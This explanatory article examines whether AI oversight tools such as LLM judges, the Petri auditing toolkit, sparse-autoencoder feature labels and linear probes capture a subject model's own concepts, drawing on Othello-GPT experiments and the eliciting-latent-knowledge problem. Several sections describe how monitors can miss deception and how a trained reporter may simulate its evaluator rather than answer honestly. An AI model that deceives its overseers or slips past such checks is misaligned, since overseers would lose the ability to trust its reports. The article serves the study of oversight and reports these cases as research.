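# Do AI Oversight Tools Describe Models in the Overseer's Concepts? Evidence and Tests

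## Four oversight tools and where their concepts come from

AI oversight means checking what an AI model does and, where possible, what happens inside it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce more text than people can read, and their inner workings are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. Developers, researchers and government institutes therefore rely on tools that turn both into words and scores. For example, a tool might label a reply as sycophantic, identify an internal signal as standing for the Golden Gate Bridge, or flag a request as a hacking attempt. The overseer is the person, team or AI system that does the checking, and the subject model is the model being checked.

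The concepts in these tools come from the overseer's side. The subject model learned its own distinctions in training, and these may not coincide with the overseer's concepts. A concept mismatch exists when the overseer's concept and the subject model's distinction sort the same inputs differently, or when one of them has no counterpart on the other side. *Position* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts, but how often they differ is an empirical question, and the evidence varies by tool.

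### How the tools work

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. It receives the text to grade along with what *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls an evaluation context, which includes instructions, criteria, worked examples and a prompt template. The overseer's concepts enter through this context. For example, a prompt printed in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) has slots for an instruction, a response and a rubric. The judge must grade "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general" and finish with a whole number from 0 to 4, so changing the rubric changes what the same judge measures.

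Petri, an open-source auditing toolkit, applies this to whole conversations. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the subject model. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as unprompted sycophancy and justifies each score in writing. *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the toolkit, lists 38 built-in dimensions, and users can also write their own. The sample rubric for power-seeking in *Scorer*, Petri's documentation page for the judge, covers both resistance to shutdown and requests for additional access, a grouping chosen by the rubric's author. If a rubric doesn't settle a case, such as a request for a password that the task requires, the judge relies on what it learned about the rubric's words in training, so the concept it applies comes partly from the rubric's author and partly from the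 judge itself.

The automatic labeller works on the subject model's insides and needs more explanation. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and each token position it computes a list of numbers, the activation. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. Many researchers assume that a meaningful concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, and that a model packs in more of these directions than the list has entries. A feature is a direction or unit that responds to some set of inputs. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

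x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the f values that pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

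No person picks these features, and they have no names at first. The names come from a pipeline like the one in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE over ten million tokens of text and collected excerpts on which each feature was active. An explainer model read 40 of these excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a short description, the feature label. A scorer model then used only the label to predict which new excerpts would activate the feature. The overseer's concepts enter when the explainer writes the label. The choice of excerpts also affects the label. Many labellers read only the top-activating texts, and Paulo and colleagues found that this often gives concise labels that fit those texts but miss the rest of what the feature responds to. Sampling evenly across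 all activation strengths can produce labels too broad to mean much.

A probe is built in the opposite order. The researcher begins with a concept, collects texts with and without it, runs them through the subject model, records the activations at some layer and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is often linear, meaning that it multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total is above a threshold. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wrote a definition of each concept and had a language model generate matched pairs of sentences. For example, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" counts as ambition, but "I need the followers to see this" does not. A second prompted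 model relabelled every sentence according to the definition, and the researchers refined its prompt until its labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time. They did all of this before the subject model processed any of the examples. The labels therefore determined which direction the probe would find, although that direction can look like the model's own concept because it comes from the model's activations.

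Abdelwahab and colleagues consider it a drawback of SAEs that nobody can choose in advance which concepts an SAE will detect. That is a drawback for someone who wants to monitor ambition, but it is closer to an advantage for someone who wants to know whether the model has a concept of ambition at all.

Finally, a reward model gives an output a single score, which developers use to train another model, the policy. To train the reward model, raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the scores so that the picked response tends to score higher. In the usual formula, the modelled probability that A is preferred to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. In use, the reward model scores each response separately and the higher score counts as the preference, as *JudgeBench* (2024) describes. The overseer's concepts enter through the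 raters' choices and any guidelines they follow, but nobody has to spell the concepts out. A rater may prefer a response because it is honest or because it is well organised, and the preference data don't show which.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

An overseer's concept can be compared with a model's by extension, the set of inputs to which a concept applies. Words can't be used for the comparison because the subject model's internal signals come without any. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats the label of a neuron (a single unit in the network) as standing for a set of strings. The label "years between 2000 and 2003", for example, stands for a set that includes "2001" and "the year before 2002", and it amounts to a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the strings in that set. Labels are often ambiguous,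 however. The paper points out that English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003.

Take an invented feature with the label "someone makes a false statement", and ten short texts.

| Text | Label applies | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| A caller poses as a bank clerk to get a PIN | yes | yes |
| A dealer swears that a crashed car was never hit | yes | yes |
| A driver reports an invented theft to collect insurance | yes | yes |
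| A child denies eating the last biscuit | yes | no |
| A spy gives a false name at a border | yes | no |
| A woman praises a haircut she dislikes | yes | no |
| A host denies that a surprise party is planned | yes | no |
| A patient hides his pain from a nurse by saying it has gone | yes | no |
| A recipe for lentil soup | no | no |
| A bus timetable | no | no |

Precision is the share of texts under the label that activate the feature, here 3 of 8, or 0.375. Recall is the share of activating texts that the label covers, here 3 of 3, or 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.75/1.375, or about 0.55. Despite perfect recall, the label is a poor description, since the feature evidently tracks lying for money.

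These numbers depend on the choice of the ten texts as well as on the label. Without the five harmless or non-commercial lies, the label would be right on every remaining text. Two concepts can apply to the same inputs in one set but to different inputs in another, so any claim that they match holds only for the inputs tested. Sorting texts into active and inactive also ignores how strongly the feature responds, which may matter when weak and strong activations mean different things.

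### Three failures

Several quite different things can be wrong when a tool gives a misleading answer.

(a) *Misapplication* occurs when the tool applies its own concept incorrectly. For example, a judge with a rubric for false statements passes the compliment about the haircut as sincere, although the rubric clearly covers it. Petri's developers warn that judge models "may interpret scoring criteria differently than intended" and advise users to check a sample of transcripts against the scores. Misapplication also includes known biases, such as the sensitivity to a response's position and length listed in *CDRRM* (2026).

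(b) *Shifted boundary.* The tool applies its concept correctly, but the subject model's concept has a different boundary. In the table above, for example, all eight statements are lies, but the feature responds to three of them.

(c) *Missing term.* The subject model has a distinction that the tool has no word for. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as a built-in limit of probing, since the researcher must choose the property beforehand. Some early methods for labelling neurons could select only from a fixed list of concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) widened the list by joining its entries with "and", "or" and "not", but added no new basic concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define "concept" to include those with no natural human description, and they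 call the study of such concepts underexplored.

Only a shifted boundary and a missing term are concept mismatches. If a tool applied its concept without error, misapplication would disappear, but the other two failures would remain because they come from a poor fit between the overseer's concept and the subject model. A clearer rubric or a stronger judge can therefore fix misapplication but not a mismatch. A careful reader can also detect misapplication without examining the subject model.

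A missing term can be mistaken for a shifted boundary. An explainer model asked for a label will usually write one, so a feature that tracks something without a name gets the nearest available words and then looks like a familiar concept with unusual boundaries. SAEs can also miss a distinction before any labelling starts, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete.

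High agreement scores offer little protection against mistaking the overseer's concepts for the model's, because most of them compare judgments that both rely on the overseer's concepts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong LLM judges agree with human preferences over 80% of the time. That figure helps show whether the judges misapply human concepts, but it doesn't measure how the judged model sorts anything. A probe's accuracy on held-out examples has a similar weakness, since the test labels come from the same definition as the training labels. High accuracy does show that the activations carry information about the property but, as Belinkov stresses, not whether the model uses that information.

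Feature labels are at least tested against the subject model's activations, but the test can be too easy. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is about 0.5. The standard score at the time used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that slightly broad labels also do well on tests of whether a label matches known activating examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder negatives, which are texts where the feature is silent but a similar feature is active. In the invented example, those would be the child, the spy and the haircut.

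Safety decisions already rely on tools like these. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic trains some safeguards from written lists of principles and combines external classifiers with linear probes, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes.

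A mismatch matters more for some of these uses than for others. If the question is whether a reply contains working malware, the overseer's concept is the right one, however the subject model represents malware. A mismatch becomes a problem when a verdict has to support a prediction. A team that finds no "deception" in a thousand transcripts may conclude that the model will be honest in untested situations, but that inference depends on the rubric's distinction between honest and deceptive replies matching a distinction in the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a safety team inspects the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer, while a feature with a harmless-sounding label continues to influence deceptive behaviour.

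### How often, and out of what

The rate of mismatches depends on whether we count concepts, verdicts or transcripts. One run of Petri's full default set, with about 170 scenarios and 38 dimensions, produces about 170 transcripts and 6,500 verdicts. If one dimension's boundary is in the wrong place, 1 concept in 38 is mismatched. That mismatch could affect only a dozen verdicts, or it could cause a wrong score in every transcript.

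Features are no easier to count. Paulo and colleagues examined an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and found that on average 15% of the features in a layer never activated in their ten-million-token sample. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%. The rate of bad labels per feature therefore depends on which corpus researchers use to determine which features are alive. It also depends on which features they select. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports separately on the 100 features whose removal does the most damage and on 100 random ones, and there is no reason to expect both groups to have the same error rate. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always state what fraction of features, behaviours or computations they examined.

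The other requirement is a way to identify the subject model's own distinction without using the tool under test. This is cleanest in small networks, such as one trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the true state of the board is known. In larger models, researchers intervene by changing an activation or an input and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Huang and colleagues use prompts of the form "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, copying its value from a prompt about a different year should change the answer to match. A judge that reads only transcripts gives researchers no internal signal to copy, so a mismatch rate per verdict is probably the hardest of these figures to obtain.

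## Reasons to expect shared or different concepts

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, so we should expect it to share some of their concepts. But it learns by predicting tokens, which doesn't require its concepts to have exactly the same boundaries as people's. There is a body of theory supporting each of these points.

### The argument for difference

In their position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) picture human concepts and machine concepts as two sets that partly overlap. They expect that even the concepts in the overlap would turn out to differ on close inspection. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" invites people to assume that the neuron's concept has the same boundaries as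 the human one. They see interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, as a communication problem and propose coining new words for machine concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that machine and human concepts differ, so the support for this has to come from their examples. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised top players, and nobody has yet identified the general concept behind it. The chess program AlphaZero provides better evidence. In work that Hewitt and colleagues describe, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So a machine can have a distinction that experts lack, and experts can learn it. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so unlike a language model, it had no particular reason to acquire human vocabulary. Even so, other researchers found correlates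 of human concepts, such as king safety, in chess engines.

Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that larger models will close the gap. They point to adversarial examples, in which a change that means nothing to a person drastically changes the model's response. If concepts are sets of inputs, each of these examples is a real disagreement between the model and the person, although such inputs may be a tiny share of what a monitor sees in practice. They add that superhuman models will widen the gap, because people by definition don't know how to do what those models do. That argument is weaker, because a model could also be superhuman by calculating further with familiar concepts.

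### Why learners might converge

The natural abstraction hypothesis starts from a claim about physical systems. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, the information about a system that matters far away from it usually has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes. If these summaries are useful to any learner, many kinds of learner should find roughly the same ones, and human concepts should be among them.

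Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into a theorem. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about everything observable but explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the environment. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
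- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

For example, X₁ and X₂ could each contain 1,000 tosses of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, and either batch gives a good estimate of it. If a second agent has another latent that also accounts for everything the batches have in common, that latent must contain the information they share about the bias, so the bias is a function of that latent. The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

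Some of an overseer's concepts fit these conditions better than others. The topic of a long text is usually clear from either half, but a lie may not be, since the statement can be in the first half of a transcript and the fact that contradicts it in the second. Redundancy then fails for that split, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that "deception" will translate. The concept may still translate, but one would need another reason to expect it.

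Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even between image models and language models. Activation vectors from two models can have different lengths, so researchers compare how each model relates inputs to one another. One measure finds the k nearest neighbours of each input in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

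Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that width and depth can each make larger models look more alike than they are. When two unrelated representations of width d are compared on n inputs, their CKA score grows roughly with d/n, so wider models score higher by chance. The neighbour score, which compares each input's k nearest neighbours, has a chance baseline of k/(n − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. Depth matters because researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could score high by chance.

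To correct for both, they shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, recomputed the score many times, and treated a high value among the shuffled scores as zero. The convergence in global measures such as CKA then largely disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs were near each other, but not in the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the best layer can remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

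Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. CKA is one of the measures Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the exact values may be unreliable. Still, a network with random weights has learned no concepts, so a high score alone isn't evidence of shared concepts.

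Even the surviving result doesn't show that models share an overseer's concepts. Two models can agree on the nearest neighbours of every text and still put the boundary of "deception" in different places, because a boundary can run between neighbours. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that two representations may have the same structure on one distribution of inputs and differ on another. Most importantly, these studies mainly compare models with each other, and models could converge on a common set of concepts that isn't the human one.

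A more modest hope is that people could come to understand a model's concepts even without sharing them at the start. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems; in the weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle implies that models do not rely heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to the model's computation but which people could never grasp. The paper presents the principle as something interpretability research needs in order to succeed, but gives no arguments for its truth and leaves the class of systems undefined. If the principle is true, no terms are permanently missing, but today's labeller or rubric may still lack the right word, just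 as grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's chess concepts.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

Whether a researcher finds the overseer's concept inside a model depends on how much freedom the search allows. Some freedom is necessary. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that spreads its variables over many units, so the researcher must translate its activations to find any variable.

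The usual test works as follows.

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with a named intermediate variable. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of items are alike in being "same" or "different", that is, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). One hypothesis is that the network first works out whether x₁ = x₂ and stores the answer.
2. An invertible function φ, the alignment map, rewrites the activation at some layer as a new list of numbers. The researcher reserves some entries of this list for the variable.
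3. The network processes two different inputs. The researcher copies the reserved entries from the second run into the first, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and lets the network finish.
4. The output should match what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy, and training adjusts φ to make it as high as possible.

Step 2 is the weak point. If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input, so a complex enough φ can calculate any variable from it and put the value in the reserved entries, whether or not the network computed that variable. To map back, φ⁻¹ only has to find some activation that leads to the required output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect map of this kind exists between any algorithm for a task and any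 network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's sequence of steps.

One set of experiments tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this, but flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with those with 31 million and 70 million. With random weights, the fit was perfect at every size.

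There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to divide the ten texts in the earlier table into two groups. A threshold on one unit can produce at most 20 of these, but a flexible map can produce them all. A linear classifier that reads 4,096 entries usually can too, because it can divide up to 4,097 texts in any way unless their activations line up in some special way. A good linear fit therefore means little until the researcher tests it on texts that weren't used to fit it.

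Restricting the map does make its score more informative about the model. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to acquire the naming skill at about training step 3,000. A flexible map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even on the random starting weights, so its score was almost uninformative about the model. A linear map's score followed the model's performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. It sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, however, which suggests that even the linear map had learned some of the task by itself.

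A second restriction is to require that the map work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on another. They describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Testing on new inputs exposes overfitting without assuming that the model stores information linearly.

An overseer who allows only linear maps may declare a concept missing when the model merely encodes it differently, but one who allows any map, however flexible, will find every concept in every model. In a small network trained on the same-or-different task, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer, while flexible ones worked at every layer. Either the network still had the variable in a non-linear form, or the flexible map reconstructed it, and Sutter and colleagues have no general way to tell which.

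Interventions on new inputs rule out more of the candidate algorithms, but sometimes more than one remains. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues in which many algorithms fit the same network.

### Translating the model or simulating the overseer

Asking the model raises a related difficulty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, whose AI protects a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the AI's internal computation must reflect this to predict the picture correctly. The aim is to train a reporter, an additional output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

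*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* converts the AI's variables into human ones. For example, the AI may have a variable for what occupies each point in space, where a person has just one for the diamond's location. The translator searches the points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. Both give the same answers whenever people can label the situation correctly. They give different answers when the camera is wrong and nobody can tell, which is when the overseer most needs the reporter. If the training labels contain human errors, the simulator fits those labels better than the translator does.

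A human simulator would agree perfectly with its overseer while adding nothing to what the overseer already believed. Mismatched concepts matter because they could lead training to favour the simulator over a translator. A translator needs a function from the AI's variables to the overseer's, and that function may become very complicated as the AI's model grows. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it could have the advantage under a training method that favours simple reporters. In the extreme case, called ontology mismatch, the AI's variables include nothing recognisable as a diamond.

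Christiano and colleagues didn't think a clean mismatch, such as an AI thinking in atoms where people think in solid objects, was very likely. They worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the AI's internal computations as abstractions at all. But they also thought it possible that language models mostly used human concepts that researchers had yet to locate.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the problem. Suppose an evaluator gives perfect feedback during training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it. A training method that has no preference among agents that perform equally well in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will simulate the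 evaluator.

Neither theorem depends on a concept mismatch. The authors assume that the agent's model of the world has the same variables as the world itself and that questions refer to them unambiguously, which they list as a limitation. Dishonest reporting is therefore possible even when all the concepts match. A mismatch would add another problem, and the authors ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerns a variable missing from the agent's model. The result doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internals, since these could select one agent over another that behaves identically.

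### Comparing people and models directly

Psychologists have long measured human concepts by asking people what comes to mind for a word. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated two such experiments with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model listed properties or situations for abstract words such as "justice". Another model sorted the answers into categories, which in the first experiment were sensory and motor experience, internal states and emotion, social content, and word association. For each category, the researchers correlated its frequency across words in people's answers with its frequency in the models' answers. They also gave the models a third experiment, in which people had rated words on given dimensions such as emotion, morality and colour.

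| Task | Words | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| List four properties | 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List five properties | 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate on 14 dimensions | 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the first experiment, models produced more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people. The model used to sort the answers doesn't explain the gap, because sorting three models' answers by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.014. Models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people, as one would expect if they were converging on something other than human concepts. If an overseer relies on an LLM judge, the judge and the subject model may therefore agree with each other but both differ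 from the person who wrote the rubric.

The models' ratings were much closer to human ones, and larger models did better on this task. Models can evidently rate words roughly as people do when the question names the dimension. Chlapanis and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found strong agreement with human ratings on non-sensory dimensions and weaker agreement on sensory and motor ones. LLM judges work from explicit criteria, so the rating task probably predicts their performance better than the listing task does. The listing task is closer to what a model does when nobody has specified the criteria.

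But neither task measures which cases people apply a concept to. One person can associate "justice" with courtrooms and another with anger, and they can still agree on which verdicts are unjust. So we can't convert a correlation of 0.33 into a share of mismatched concepts.

Some evidence suggests that models arrange everyday objects in a more human-like way. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compared the activations of two image classifiers on 100 pictures each of cats, dogs and cars. Cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. The paper also reports a similar test of two language models on text, which divided the distance between two groups of sentences by the typical distance within a group, so that 1 means no separation. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the score was 1.406 between computer science and Shakespeare, and 1.012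 between hate speech and other tweets.

This study is small, and it is easy to read too much into the last figure. The measure averages over each whole sentence, and all the tweets came from the 2020 US election, so their shared subject matter may hide a distinction that the model has. People also disagree about what counts as hate speech. Even so, most concepts in an oversight rubric are more like hate speech than like objects such as cats, so evidence about objects offers limited reassurance.

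### Possibility and frequency

The theoretical results concern what can happen. Christiano and colleagues are explicit about this, developing their ideas as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable case in which it fails, however unlikely. This is a sensible way to look for methods that never fail, but it doesn't show how common the failures are. Friedl and colleagues likewise prove that training may produce a simulator, but they don't give a probability that it will. On the other side, Wentworth and Lorell prove that latents can be translated if they meet certain conditions, but how many of an overseer's concepts meet those conditions is an empirical question.

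## Small models whose own coding is known

Board games provide some of the clearest evidence that mismatches occur, because an ordinary program can compute the true position after every move and anyone can check a proposed coding against it.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, such as E3 or C5, and learned to predict the next square without being given the rules or told that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01%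 of the time. When the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the state of the board in a non-linear form.

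Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in the same network, which represents each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, but with colour labels linear probes never got above 75%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network and got nearly the same figures. The likely reason they give is that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's, so the network needs one rule for both players instead of the two it would need if it coded by colour.

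Each move changes the two codings differently. Let c = 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p = 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then m = c·p is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Each move reverses the sign of p, so a disc that stays black alternates between "mine" and "yours". A flipped disc changes colour but is still "yours" for the next player.

Suppose the activations contain m and p as separate linear signals. A linear probe for colour computes a score a·m + b·p + k and classifies a disc as black if the score is positive. Black discs have (m, p) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Those two scores must both be positive, and they add up to 2k, so k must be positive. White discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Their scores also add up to 2k but must not be positive, so k can't be positive either. No choice of a, b and k therefore classifies all four cases correctly. A probe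 with a hidden layer can do so because it can compute the product m·p, which equals c.

We'd expect a score of about 75% from a probe that can't detect colour. Over a whole game, a little under half of the squares are empty, and "empty" means the same in both codings. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 73%.

A test that used only positions with black to move could have missed this mismatch, because c and m are identical in those positions. A linear colour probe would have looked nearly perfect, but the same probe would have got nearly every disc wrong on positions with white to move.

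Interventions can miss the problem too. Li and colleagues edited the activations until their colour probe classified one disc as the other colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Nanda and colleagues counted the errors by comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They found an average of 2.7 errors per position without an edit and 0.12 with the colour-based edit. This shows that the network uses its representation of the board, but not which coding it uses, because within a single position changing a disc's colour is the same as swapping "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues' own edit is better evidence because it adds the same "mine" or "yours" direction whoever is to move. It did at least as well, with an average of 0.10 errors. They also found that some attention heads, the components that gather information from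 earlier moves, use only one player's moves and switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

The network doesn't always use its representation of the board, even where a probe can read it. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the activations, edits to the middle layers changed the predictions most. Edits to the last two layers hardly changed them, although the probe was close to its highest accuracy there. In a one-layer network the probe also worked well, but edits had little effect. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, their network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it has simpler methods for nearly full boards.

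Nanda and colleagues also found a signal that nobody had set out to find. It was linear and marked discs that had just flipped, which a description of the board doesn't need. Subtracting this signal for one disc changed the predicted moves largely as if the disc had not flipped. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe individual neurons with short rules about mine, yours and empty squares, the latest move and the latest flips. In one layer, the rules fitted 913 of 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7), so more than half lacked a good short description even though the rules used the right vocabulary for the board. Those neurons may need longer rules, since the method allowed at most four conditions in a row, or they may work only in combination.

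Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that probes can pick up spurious correlations, so they tried a method without board labels. They trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello games and looked for linear maps from one model's activations to another's. The models' representations lined up closely, which makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one network. But such a map could work equally well whether the models all used colours or all used mine and yours, so it can't show which coding they share.

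### What a probe score is worth

A score of 75% might still suggest that Othello-GPT represents colour to some extent. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this by measuring how well one can do without the network. The *floor* is the accuracy of a predictor that has only some simple facts about the input. The *ceiling* is the best accuracy that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

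U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. Garg used three floors, each with more information about the moves than the last, but none of them computed which discs had flipped. On 1,000 new random games, a linear probe scored 0.745 when discs were labelled by colour and 0.986 when they were labelled "mine" or "yours", meaning the current player's or the opponent's.

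| Information behind the floor | Floor, colour | U, colour probe | Floor, mine/yours | U, mine/yours probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also whether the square is among the last four moves, and whose move it was | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed a disc on the square, and how long ago | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With the rounded numbers, the colour probe's result above the strictest floor is (0.745 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or about −0.28, and Garg's unrounded figures give −0.30. The result is negative because the probe scored below the floor, which is what someone would score by remembering who placed each disc and ignoring every flip since.

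Some of the shortfall comes from comparing a linear probe with a floor that could use non-linear methods. When Garg made the floor linear too, it dropped to 0.76 and U rose to −0.07. The conclusion stays the same, because adding the activations to the simple facts changed a linear predictor's accuracy by −0.001 for colour and by +0.18 for mine and yours.

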